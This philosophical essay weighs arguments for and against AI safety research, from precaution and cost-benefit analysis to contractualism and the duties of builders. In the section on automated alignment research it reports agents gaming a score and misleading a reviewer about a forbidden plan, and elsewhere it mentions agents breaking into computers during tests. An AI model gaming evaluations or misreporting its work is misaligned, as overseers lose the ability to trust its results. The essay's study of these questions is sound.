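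Sunstein's earlier defence of precaution depends more on expected utility. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) gives three reasons for guarding against catastrophes: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, risk differs from uncertainty, and politicians tend to delay when the burdens are immediate and the benefits are in the distant future. The third is a good reason to worry that governments will do too little about AI, but it assumes that the precautions are worth having. *Maximin* (Sunstein 2020) calls maximin a terrible idea for regulation in general and lists four conditions under which it is attractive. Under two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may support the precaution anyway.

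Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require people to restrict an activity until someone shows it is safe. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that these versions give no guidance, because every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. The philosopher Daniel Steel tries to solve this problem by requiring precautions to be proportionate. On his account, the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also condemn it (consistency), and among the precautions that pass this test, people should prefer the less costly ones (efficiency).

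A ban on AI is hard to justify consistently. If a plausible story about how AI could kill everyone is enough to forbid AI, then a plausible story about a plague that only AI could have stopped is enough to forbid the ban. Safety research is easier to justify consistently, provided that it doesn't make AI more dangerous. Efficiency also favours research over a ban, but only if research would be enough to prevent the catastrophe, which nobody yet knows.

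Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, doubt that principles of this kind can guide real policy. Rawls imagined one person choosing between two well-defined options. On climate change, many governments choose separately, nobody knows in enough detail what a carbon-free energy system would look like, and some of the remedies may carry catastrophic risks of their own. AI policy has the same problems. Nobody can simply choose to make AI safe, because nobody knows how to do it. This is a reason to distrust anyone who derives a detailed policy from a principle, but it is also a reason to do research to find out what the options are.

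### Disasters that are merely possible

Gardiner excludes unrealistic threats, but some people argue from possibility alone. In *Great Uncertainty*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) calls an argument a "mere possibility argument" if it draws a conclusion just from the fact that a choice may have certain consequences. His subject was nanotechnology. Opponents wanted to stop it because it could be disastrous, and enthusiasts wanted to develop it because it could solve many of humanity's problems.

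Someone who says that a thing can happen sometimes leaves out evidence about how often it does. In one of Hansson's examples, a smoker is told that cigarettes can kill him. He replies that according to the newspapers eggs, meat and milk can be deadly too, and he can't give up everything. He wrongly treats the two claims as equal, when doctors know a great deal about how often cigarettes kill people. In other cases the speaker has no such evidence. *Beware arguments from possibility* points out that someone who calls an idea possible may mean only that he hasn't noticed anything wrong with it, which tells us about the limits of his reasoning.

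The philosopher Neil Manson explained in 2002 that the mere possibility of a catastrophe can't justify a precaution, because it is always possible that the precaution will lead to a catastrophe too. Hiring a safety researcher might start a nuclear war through a chain of events nobody could foresee, and so might not hiring her. Arguing from mere possibility has the same weakness as Pascal's argument that people should believe in God in case he exists. For all anyone knows, God rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe things to avoid future harm.

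Ord and colleagues faced a version of this objection, because by their reasoning nobody can entirely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They reply that since there is no plausible way for the pencil to do this, not dropping it is just as likely to be fatal, and the two possibilities balance. A mechanism that makes only one of the two choices dangerous would upset that balance. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes a precautionary principle that says to phase out or significantly restrict an activity when there is "a scientifically plausible mechanism" by which it can lead to a catastrophe. The condition is sensible, but the remedy is drastic when the mechanism is only plausible.

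Researchers have described a mechanism by which AI could kill everyone. Flawed rewards lead a system to develop unintended goals, and it ignores limits in pursuing them. Researchers have seen each of these steps on a small scale. No one has described a comparable mechanism by which a typical piece of safety research, such as a study of why an agent ignored its instructions, would kill everyone.

Hansson (2011), in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, sets out his own five-step procedure for judging such arguments. The first step is to search for possibilities that point in different directions. In the second, scientists refute or sharpen as many of these as they can. The third is to check for symmetry, which is how to deal with the two nuclear wars. The fourth is to judge how serious the remaining possibilities are by three features: novelty, effects without limits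 in space or time, and interference with complex systems.

Novelty matters because people have no past record to judge the risk by. The Large Hadron Collider was less novel than it seemed, since cosmic rays have been producing more energetic collisions for billions of years. AI that greatly exceeds human ability has no such precedent. Most new AI products, such as programs for sorting email, differ only slightly from last year's, so novelty gives little reason to worry about them.

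Harm from AI could spread further and last longer than harm from an explosion at a chemical plant, which does most of its damage nearby and is over in a day. Software can spread around the world in minutes, and extinction would be permanent. The AI incidents of 2026 all stayed limited, so this difference also applies mainly to systems more capable than today's.

The third feature applies sooner. When settlers released a few rabbits in Australia, they couldn't foresee the consequences because they didn't understand the ecosystem. Financial markets, power grids and elections are also complex systems that nobody fully understands, and people are already connecting AI to some of them. Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophes would begin this way.

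Serious people describe disasters that could follow from building advanced AI and from not building it, so the risks on that question are fairly symmetrical. They are much less symmetrical on the question of whether to study AI's dangers.

Advanced AI therefore has all of Hansson's features, but the internet had them too. It was new, it reached everywhere, and it changed markets and politics in ways that nobody predicted, yet it hasn't come close to wiping out humanity. A possibility with these features deserves a closer look, but most such possibilities will probably turn out to be harmless.

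Hansson's last step is to look for a choice that people could defend in retrospect however things turn out. If they fund safety research and AI proves harmless, they will have wasted some money, as people do on fire extinguishers they never use. If they refuse and AI proves disastrous, it is hard to imagine how they could defend the refusal. If AI proved harmless, a halt would be harder to defend than research, because someone would have to justify it to the families of patients whom AI could have cured.

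### The argument from infinite loss

Another way to avoid estimating probabilities is to make the loss infinite. Leben, in *Pascal’s Artificial Intelligence Wager*, sets out an argument against creating advanced AI:

1. If an event has a plausible likelihood of infinite losses, its risk outweighs any finite benefits.
2. The destruction of humanity by AI would be an infinite loss.
3. There is a plausible likelihood that AI will destroy humanity.
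4. Therefore, the risks of AI outweigh any potential benefits.

The word "plausible" is meant to exclude cases like the black hole at CERN. Leben finds every premise extremely credible, but argues that the same reasoning applies to not creating AI. Humanity may face a threat it can survive only with the help of superintelligence. If that is also plausible, not creating AI risks an infinite loss too. Leben concludes that the two infinite losses cancel out, that the finite benefits decide the matter, and that people should build AI because it might end poverty and disease.

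The infinite quantities in this reversal don't cancel, because infinity minus infinity has no definite value. Treating a loss as infinite also hides differences in probability, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of an infinite loss has the same expected value as a nine-in-ten chance. By this measure, research that reduced the risk from 10% to 1% would achieve nothing, because the expected loss would be infinite before and after. Anyone who wants to justify safety research should therefore reject the second premise. This is easy to do, because the death of eight billion people is a finite loss, and so is the loss of Bostrom's 10³⁰ future lives.

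If the losses are finite, the probabilities matter again, and we can use evidence to decide between Leben's two catastrophes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate of about one in a billion per year for the impact of a large asteroid. If humanity waited a century before building superintelligence, the risk of such an impact during that time would be about 1 in 10 million, which is 40,000 times smaller than the lowest of the median estimates for AI. Nuclear war and artificial diseases are much more likely than an asteroid impact, but their risks are harder to compare with AI's, partly because AI could help cause them as well as prevent them.

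Leben also considers only two options, creating AI and not creating it. A third is to create it while studying how to make it safe. This would reduce the risk of the first catastrophe and, unless the research delayed AI for a very long time, would hardly affect the risk of the second. Someone who thinks the two catastrophes are equally likely, and so can't tell whether people should build superintelligence, still has a reason to want the research.

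## Do moral views that do not maximise value support the research?

Utilitarians judge an act by how much well-being it can be expected to produce, and many include the well-being of people who may never be born. Most people have less systematic moral views. They care more about people who are already alive, think everyone has rights, and expect those who make dangerous things to be careful with them.

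### People alive today

American government agencies use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on keeping people alive. They find out what people will pay for a little more safety, either by asking them or by looking at what they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life.

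The United States has about 330 million people. If its government could lower the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all of them by 0.1 percentage points, the benefit would be

330,000,000 × 0.001 × $10,000,000 = $3.3 trillion

This counts no future generations and no foreigners.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make a more cautious calculation of the same kind. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people out of fewer than 9 billion, so each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in it. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Even if the benefit comes ten years after the spending and is discounted by 7% a year, it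 is worth $646 billion. They propose measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. About 80% of the years of life saved would belong to Americans already alive, so the measures would be worth their cost even if nobody else counted.

The weak point is the estimate that the measures would lower the risk of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit our present evidence, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, which seems reasonable, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. It also applies to the whole set of measures, and most of the money would go to preventing pandemics. Work on AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion, which, at the same cautious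 prices, would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

They avoid the vast-stakes argument because it would justify too much. A government that acted on it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies where residents would train to rebuild civilisation, and voters would soon remove that government. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, people would pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them. But this is still an expected-value estimate, with a probability, a number of deaths and a price for each death, so it justifies the research without expected-utility estimates only in the weak sense.

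In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) also leaves future generations out of his main calculation and arrives at much larger sums. If a life is worth $10 million, sparing one person a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. He points out that Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output to limit deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

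His main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's national output would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Since nobody knows the right assumptions, he ran 10 million simulations with different ones. The best amount averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations, but zero in 33.1%.

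The zeros come from a simple condition. Spending is worthwhile only if, roughly,

ξ × T × W > 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's output would remove, T is the number of years available, and W is the value of the lives that the removable risk threatens, measured in years of output. In the main example this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were only a fifth as effective, it would be 0.6, and the best amount would be nothing at all. Jones told Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That may be so, but someone who doubts that money can make AI safer can use the same model to defend spending nothing.

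People now alive may also gain a great deal from AI. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and calculates how long people should use it. The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, they should use the AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold with a 1 in 3 chance of extinction along the way. If the benefit falls faster, as many economists assume, they should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. On either assumption, they should never start if the risk is 2% a year.

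Longer lives would make people more willing to take the risk, even if they care little about extra money. In an article from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, Jones says that if AI halved mortality, the acceptable risk would rise from 4% to 25% or more.

These gains are a reason not to stop AI, and they also count against any research that delays it. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually halve that number, each year of delay would mean about 30 million more deaths, or nearly 0.4% of everyone alive. For people now living, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk of extinction by at least 0.4 percentage points or so. Research done while companies continue to build AI doesn't have to meet this threshold, because it causes no delay.

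### What each person could object to

Some philosophers refuse to add up benefits to different people. Contractualists, who follow T. M. Scanlon, think an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. They compare people's objections one at a time. Suppose a factory could take a cent off the price of everybody's phone by letting one worker breathe a deadly gas. A cent for each of 8 billion people is $80 million, eight times the value of a statistical life. But no customer's objection to paying another cent is nearly as strong as the worker's objection to dying, so on this view the factory must protect the worker.

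People who never come to exist can't object, so the size of the future doesn't matter here. Strictly speaking, the size of the present population doesn't matter either, because a 1 in 1,000 risk of death gives each person the same objection whether it threatens one village or the whole world.

Suppose a principle allowed companies to build advanced AI without studying its dangers. Anyone alive could object that the companies were risking her life when they could have made AI safer at little cost. The strongest objection to requiring the research would probably come from whoever had to pay for it. If American taxpayers paid the $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley allow for AI, it would cost each of them a few dollars a year. That is a weak objection to lowering someone's risk of death, unless the research would achieve almost nothing. The first objection is so much stronger that we can compare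 the two without multiplying anything, so the argument passes both the middle and the strong tests.

A contractualist would find it much harder to defend a halt. A patient whose disease will kill her in five years might have a 1 in 20 chance that AI will cure it in time, and she would lose that chance if development stopped. A healthy person might face a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying if development continues. The patient has the stronger objection, and the healthy person's objection doesn't become stronger because billions of others share it.

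Contractualists also disagree about whether to judge a risk before or after anyone knows who will suffer. Suppose a vaccine spares people a week in bed but kills one in a million. Many people would gladly accept it beforehand. But if 10 million people take it, about ten will die, and each of them will lose far more than anyone else gains. A contractualist who looks only at the results would have to forbid the vaccine. Extinction is different because the same disaster would kill everyone. Most likely it won't happen, and if it does, there will be no survivors for whose sake the others were sacrificed, so the objection must be to the risk itself.

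Some people believe that imposing a risk of death on someone without her consent violates her rights, even if she comes to no harm. If a stranger spins a revolver with one bullet in its 1,000 chambers, points it at you while you sleep, and pulls the trigger, he has surely wronged you, even if nothing happens and you never find out. Developers of advanced AI may be doing something similar to everyone, and hardly anyone has agreed to it.

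People routinely impose risks on each other without consent. Drivers don't ask pedestrians for permission, for example, though about 41,000 people die on American roads each year, a risk of roughly 1 in 8,000 for the average resident. If every risk imposed without consent violated a right, nobody could permissibly drive, fly a plane over a house, or go to work with a cold.

So there must be some difference between the driver and the man with the revolver. Nearly everyone benefits from roads, including pedestrians, whose food arrives by truck. Drivers have to obey speed limits and maintain their brakes, and their insurance pays the people they injure. AI developers could say that everyone will benefit from AI too, though nobody has guaranteed that a farmer in Malawi will get her share of any cures it produces. Developers can't compensate anyone for extinction, because nobody would be left,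 so it is even more important that they take care. A developer who has made no effort to learn what would make her system safe can't claim to have been careful, any more than a driver who has never checked his brakes can excuse himself by saying that all driving is risky.

A right not to face careless risks is more plausible than a right not to face any risk. It gives developers a reason to do safety research and governments a reason to require it. It gives a private donor who has put nobody in danger much less reason to fund it.

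### What builders owe

An engineer who designs a bridge has to check that it will stand. Suppose the final check costs $1 million and lowers the chance of a collapse that would kill 20 people by one percentage point. The check saves 0.2 lives in expectation, at $5 million per life. If a charity could save a life for $5,000, the same money would save 200 lives. An engineer who maximised expected lives saved would skip the check and give the money to the charity. Nobody would accept this reasoning as a defence if the bridge fell, and many people would be angry to learn of it even while the bridge was standing.

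She has this duty because she is asking people to drive over something she made and they can't check it for themselves. She doesn't owe the same check to every bridge in the world, and a passer-by with $1 million may well give it to the charity. Similarly, a company that builds advanced AI may owe safety research even if the money would do more good elsewhere. This duty passes the strong test because it remains even when an expected-utility calculation goes against it.

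The duty depends partly on probability. An engineer has to protect her bridge from dangers that a competent person would foresee, such as wind, rust and heavy trucks, but not from meteorites. AI developers can foresee that their systems may ignore limits, since their agents have already broken into other companies' computers during tests.

AI developers lack the established methods that engineers have, but this adds to their duty to look for reliable ways to make AI safe. An engineer who wants to use a new kind of concrete must test it first, because she has no record to rely on. If she can't find out by testing whether it is strong enough, she should use something else. A company can likewise meet its duty by not building the system, so someone who thinks that nobody should build advanced AI can accept this argument and still conclude that companies should close their projects rather than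 hire more researchers.

Companies often answer that if they don't build the system, someone less careful will. In Gilson's interview, Jones describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company's best choice leads to a worse result for all. Each reasons that the others will race whatever it does, and that it may be safer than they are. This argument could excuse building the system but not building it carelessly, because it assumes that the company is more careful than its rivals.

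Companies may neglect their duty because those that spend more time on safety may fall behind. Jones suggests a tax on GPUs, the chips that companies use to train and run AI, to pay for safety research. Each company would then have to pay whether or not it was conscientious, just as builders have to pay for inspections.

### Caution and the far future

People who dislike risk may not all favour safety research. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that some of them should prefer extinction if they also take the vast future into account.

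He uses Buchak's theory of cautious choice. Let R be a function that shrinks probabilities, such as squaring them. Then the weight of each outcome is

R(chance of doing at least this well) − R(chance of doing better)

The caution that leads someone to choose law school over music school has stranger results when the stakes are enormous. Suppose that extinction has a value of 0, and that survival leads to one of three futures:

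| If humanity survives | Value | Probability | Weight after squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wonderful long future | 10,000 | 5% | 0.25% |
| Ordinary future | 1 | 94% | 97.76% |
| Terrible long future | −10,000 | 1% | 1.99% |

The expected value of survival is 500 + 0.94 − 100, or about 401. With the cautious weights it is 25 + 0.98 − 199, or about −173, which is worse than extinction. These weights give the terrible future eight times as much weight as the wonderful one, although it is only a fifth as likely.

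If we count only people who are already alive, and both long futures would begin after their deaths, survival is worth 1 to them in every case and extinction is worth 0, so they prefer to survive however cautious they are. Even if the terrible future began in their lifetimes and was as bad for them as an ordinary life is good, survival would still score 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. The probabilities and the attitude to risk are the same as before, so the preference for extinction came from counting the enormous future.

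Pettigrew's own figures are more extreme. In his best case, 10 billion people live in great happiness for a billion years, which he values at 10¹⁹. In his worst case, the same number live in misery for as long, which he values at −10¹⁹. He gives the happy future a 1 in 100,000 chance and the miserable one a 1 in 10 million chance. A donation that lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 would then add about a billion very happy years of life in expectation. But suppose a donor is moderately cautious, like a birdwatcher who would rather be sure of seeing about 35 new species than have an even chance of seeing 100 or none. That donor should instead give to a charity that works towards a painless end for humanity.

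Pettigrew also argues that even people who don't mind risk should act cautiously on behalf of others. Suppose the leader of eight roped climbers reaches a point where a fall would badly injure all of them. Five would go on and three would turn back, but she has no time to ask. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because the preferences of cautious people should count for more when others might get hurt. He suspects that, because most people dislike risk, everyone should give to the charity for ending humanity.

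Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, non-identity, and extinction*, doubt that we need to consider other people's attitudes to risk at all. They also raise a version of the non-identity problem, which arises because what we do now affects which people will exist later. The climbers are the same eight people whether they go on or turn back, but who exists varies across Pettigrew's possible futures. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that people shouldn't hasten extinction even if a lot of caution is appropriate.

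Pettigrew himself is undecided about his conclusion, and he expects many readers to take it as proof that longtermists, who give priority to the far future, measure value wrongly. He also considers adding value for art and science, which would make the good future better without making the bad one worse. In the small example, the wonderful future would have to be worth about eight times as much before the cautious person preferred survival.

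A better reply is that safety research in particular may prevent terrible futures as well as extinction. These include futures in which an AI keeps people alive in misery or a permanent dictatorship uses AI to control everyone. If research cut the chance of the terrible future in the table from 1% to 0.1%, and the ordinary future became that much more likely, survival would score about 6 instead of −173, and a cautious person would prefer it to extinction. The research would have to be the right kind, however, since work that made AI perfectly obedient could also help a dictator.

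### If AI took our place

The researcher Matthew Barnett has a different objection to arguments based on the vast future. If an asteroid killed everyone, there might never be another civilisation, but AI systems that killed everyone could go on to build one themselves, and it might contain as much happiness as ours would have. A utilitarian who counts all minds equally therefore can't assume that the future would be lost. Barnett thinks the usual case for delaying AI depends on a preference for the human species, which is not a utilitarian assumption.

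He accepts that a utilitarian could argue for delay in other ways, for example by showing that AI systems would have no experiences or would cause great suffering, but he complains that people who want a delay seldom offer such evidence. Critics reply that he has no evidence that an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one. That is true, but if nobody knows how the two compare, the research's value is much harder to estimate on the vast-stakes argument, because most of the future lives in that argument might exist whether or not humanity does.

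Barnett's point barely weakens the other views. If burglars murdered a family and then ran its farm well, the good harvests would not excuse the murders. An AI takeover would likewise kill people now alive, whatever the AI systems did afterwards, and Barnett agrees that this would be terrible for them. He adds that the same people have a strong interest in the cures AI might bring, and thinks that anyone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15% has good reason to want AI sooner. That is an argument against delaying AI, and such a person can still want companies to study the danger in the meantime.

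Caring about humanity in particular is not obviously a mistake either. Handfield argues in *A good exit* that the most important reasons for prolonging the species are partial, meaning they come from the attachments and projects of particular people, in this case the last few generations. He expects the impartial reasons to favour ending the species eventually. A woman can want her grandchildren to grow up, and somebody to go on speaking her language, without believing that they are worth more than any mind that might replace them.

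## Does danger make research the right response?

Someone can accept that advanced AI would be dangerous and still doubt that people should respond with research. The research might achieve nothing, it might make AI more dangerous, or a ban might work better.

### Can anyone study a danger that doesn't exist yet?

Fergusq objected to Chappell that nobody can study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist. But engineers do something close to this whenever they design a new kind of bridge or rocket. They test the parts and use physics to work out limits on what the whole can do. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) think powerful AI will need formal arguments of this kind as well as tests, since nobody would want to find out by experiment whether a system would overthrow human society.

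Lessons from weak systems may not apply to strong ones. Critch and Krueger wrote in 2020 that the AI systems then in use posed no existential risk, but that solving their safety problems might help with later systems that did. They warned that a method that worked on current systems but failed on more powerful ones could give people a false sense of security. They considered it an important research problem to work out which methods will still work on more powerful systems.

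The objection was stronger in 2010, when no AI system was capable enough to deceive its users or break into a company's computers. Researchers can now produce small versions of such failures on purpose, try to train them away, and measure the result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this for ten kinds of failure in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. These included telling users what they want to hear, lying under pressure, seeking power needlessly, inventing facts, and obeying instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document.

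The researchers in this study were AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Five of them worked on one failure at a time in a small, freely available model, for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and sent it to a separate evaluator. The agents shared their results with each other. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions, and the evaluator disqualified any model that had become clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

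The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

(score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has made half of the possible improvement. Each failure had three to five tests, and the evaluator combined their scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root. If one test showed no improvement, the combined score was zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by preparing a model for a single test.

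For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains persisted in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The humans had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' best result was the highest of about 150 noisy scores.

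In two experiments on models that tell users what they want to hear, the full team of agents achieved 23% and 29% of the possible improvement.

A further experiment was closer to the situation people may face with advanced AI, where a weaker system has to help make a stronger one safe. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a test covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. But the early version had already received some of that safety training, and Opus 4.8 is only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5.

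All of this work concerned failures that people already know how to measure. If nobody has thought of a failure, the agents have no test to improve on. Some failures may appear only when a system works on its own for days, and then nobody could try hundreds of remedies in a weekend. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. A model that had learned to behave well only during tests would pass them, which is the problem Bostrom called the treacherous turn.

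Chen and colleagues also caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. The agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and agents that tried harder could make safety research look far more successful than it was. Two of the paper's three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, which sells the models that did the research.

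The study shows that research can reduce several of the failures people worry about, at least in present systems, so the work is not hopeless. But it doesn't establish that anyone can make superintelligence safe.

### Why start before the danger is certain?

Suppose that superintelligence will arrive in 20 years, and that making it safe will take 5, 15 or 30 years of research. If people start now, they will finish in time if the work takes 5 or 15 years. If they wait ten years for better evidence of the danger, they will finish in time only if it takes 5. Waiting therefore makes a difference only in the 15-year case, where it would be disastrous. As long as that case is credible, it is a reason to start now, even without an estimate of its probability.

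Critch and Krueger give a similar argument based on how little anyone knows about when advanced AI will arrive. They cite a 2016 survey in which machine learning researchers, on average, gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within nine years, and a 50% chance within 45 years. Asian respondents expected it in 30 years and North Americans in 74. Given this disagreement, Critch and Krueger think it prudent to do some of the research immediately. In the same survey, 48% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to reducing the risks of AI, and 12% wanted less.

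One reason to wait is that later researchers will have better tools and more capable systems to study. The speed of automated researchers supports this, since a week of their work may replace years of ours. But the automated researchers relied heavily on earlier human work. When they tried to stop models from telling users what they wanted to hear, 98% of their methods built on an approach that human researchers had published in 2023. Without the survey of earlier research, their score on this problem fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although Chen and colleagues ran each version only once. People had also designed many of the tests that the automated researchers used to judge their progress. If safety research becomes much faster later on, the best use of the time until then may be finding out what advanced AI could do wrong and how to measure it.

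Even finding out whether a danger exists can take decades. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) gives the example of climate change. Early in the twentieth century, the scientists Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and the modern consensus formed in the 1980s and 1990s. More money in 1910 might not have helped much, because the necessary computers did not exist. But a government that refused to pay for any climate research until it had certainty would have waited far longer for an answer.

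People often fix a new technology's problems as they appear, and Nielsen thinks this usually works well. When scientists found that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed to phase them out. He expects the same approach to solve many early problems with AI. The approach fails if the first serious problem is too large to recover from, or if the technology improves faster than institutions can adapt. Experts don't always see these changes coming. Admiral William Leahy, for example, had taught physics and chemistry, but he told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

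### Could safety measures make the disaster worse?

Imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb to a height where the fall would kill her, so you shouldn't give it to her. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures for AI may be like the chalk. In outline, the argument is:

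1. A safety failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful you expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse you should expect the world to be.
3. You should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if people take safety measures than if they don't.
4. If you expect an act to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.
5. Therefore, people shouldn't take safety measures for AI.

They count an event as a failure if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths. They don't object to safety measures in general. For example, surgeons should sterilise their instruments, because a clean scalpel doesn't become more powerful every year. They offer the argument as a puzzle and challenge readers to find the false premise. The reasoning looks sound, but hardly anyone can believe the conclusion.

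Whether failure is certain depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of failure stays at 1% a year, the cumulative chance is 63% after one century and over 99% after five centuries. If the annual chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the cumulative chance never reaches 2%. An optimist can therefore reject the first premise by claiming that safety will improve fast enough.

Cappelen and colleagues think the risk is unlikely to halve every year for ever. Safety measures depend on fallible people, such as programmers and regulators. Near-perfect safety requires great precision, while a powerful system can do enormous damage without it. If safety and danger grow together, a disaster could happen even if danger is ahead only briefly, and the later it happens, the worse it will be. These are good reasons to doubt that the risk will keep halving, but they matter most if AI keeps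 becoming more powerful, and people could stop at a level they were able to manage.

The argument can still hold if disaster is not certain. Suppose that without safety measures, an early failure would certainly kill 10,000 people, and everyone would then give up on powerful AI. With safety measures, there is only a 1% chance of failure, but it would kill all eight billion people. The expected death toll with the measures would be 80 million, 8,000 times the toll without them.

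The weaker assumption in this example is that the early failure would prevent the later one. A climber who breaks her ankle goes home, but AI companies might pause for a month and then continue, and the early deaths would then add to the later ones. Cappelen and colleagues give a similar example in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but you should obviously save it anyway, because the town and the city will be destroyed either way.

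They reply that AI is different because nobody can be sure of the later disaster. A superintelligent system might ignore us, much as we ignore ants. An attack on the village might also prompt the town to defend itself. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on whether a small disaster would make people stop, and whether it would do so more reliably than safety measures would prevent a large one. The break-ins of 2026 alarmed many people, but companies went on developing more capable models. Those incidents killed nobody, and 10,000 deaths would presumably have a greater effect, but it would be reckless to count on them to make people stop.

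Safety research can also provide warnings without anyone dying. When the UK AI Security Institute let a model attack simulated targets, it found a dangerous tendency before the model could harm anyone. Such tests reveal failures earlier, while AI is less powerful, much as a climber can fall safely from a low practice wall with a mat, whereas chalk delays the fall. The argument is therefore much weaker against research that exposes problems than against measures that hide them until AI is more powerful.

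The argument is also weaker against measures that limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues accept that handles on the rock face could be a great idea, even if the climber gets higher, because she could grab them as she fell. They worry more about measures that make the time of failure less predictable. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before failure. A failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If failure is equally likely in year 5 or year 15, the average date is the same, but the expected damage is (25 + 225) ÷ 2 = 125 units.

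Even if all the premises are true, they don't support continuing to build AI without safety measures. If a climber will fall if she keeps going, the obvious response is to persuade her to come down. Cappelen and colleagues accordingly mention three possible consequences of their argument: a ban on some kinds of AI research, restrictions on hardware, and a move away from some kinds of safety work.

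### Does safety research speed up AI?

Safety research could also increase the danger by helping companies build powerful AI sooner. Nielsen's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes it more likely to give the kind they prefer. The researcher Paul Christiano developed the method from the mid-2010s to align AI with what people want. Earlier chatbots had often been offensive, but the method made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the fastest-adopted consumer products in history. ChatGPT's success helped start a race to build superintelligence.

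Nielsen thinks much alignment work reduces some risks but makes AI more attractive to customers and investors. He believes many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have raised the chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

Nielsen thinks the basic problem is the power that superintelligence would give to whoever uses it, even if it never escapes human control. Once developers know how to make a well-behaved system, others can use the same techniques to make a badly behaved one, or remove the restrictions from an existing one. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made a public model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic agent.

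The history of ChatGPT makes this worry plausible but doesn't show how large the effect is. Companies had good reason to make their chatbots polite, and would probably have found another method if Christiano hadn't developed his. Research can also speed up AI and still be worth doing. If it brought superintelligence forward by one year, but brought the knowledge needed to make it safe forward by three, people would have gained two years, though nobody can measure either figure with any confidence.

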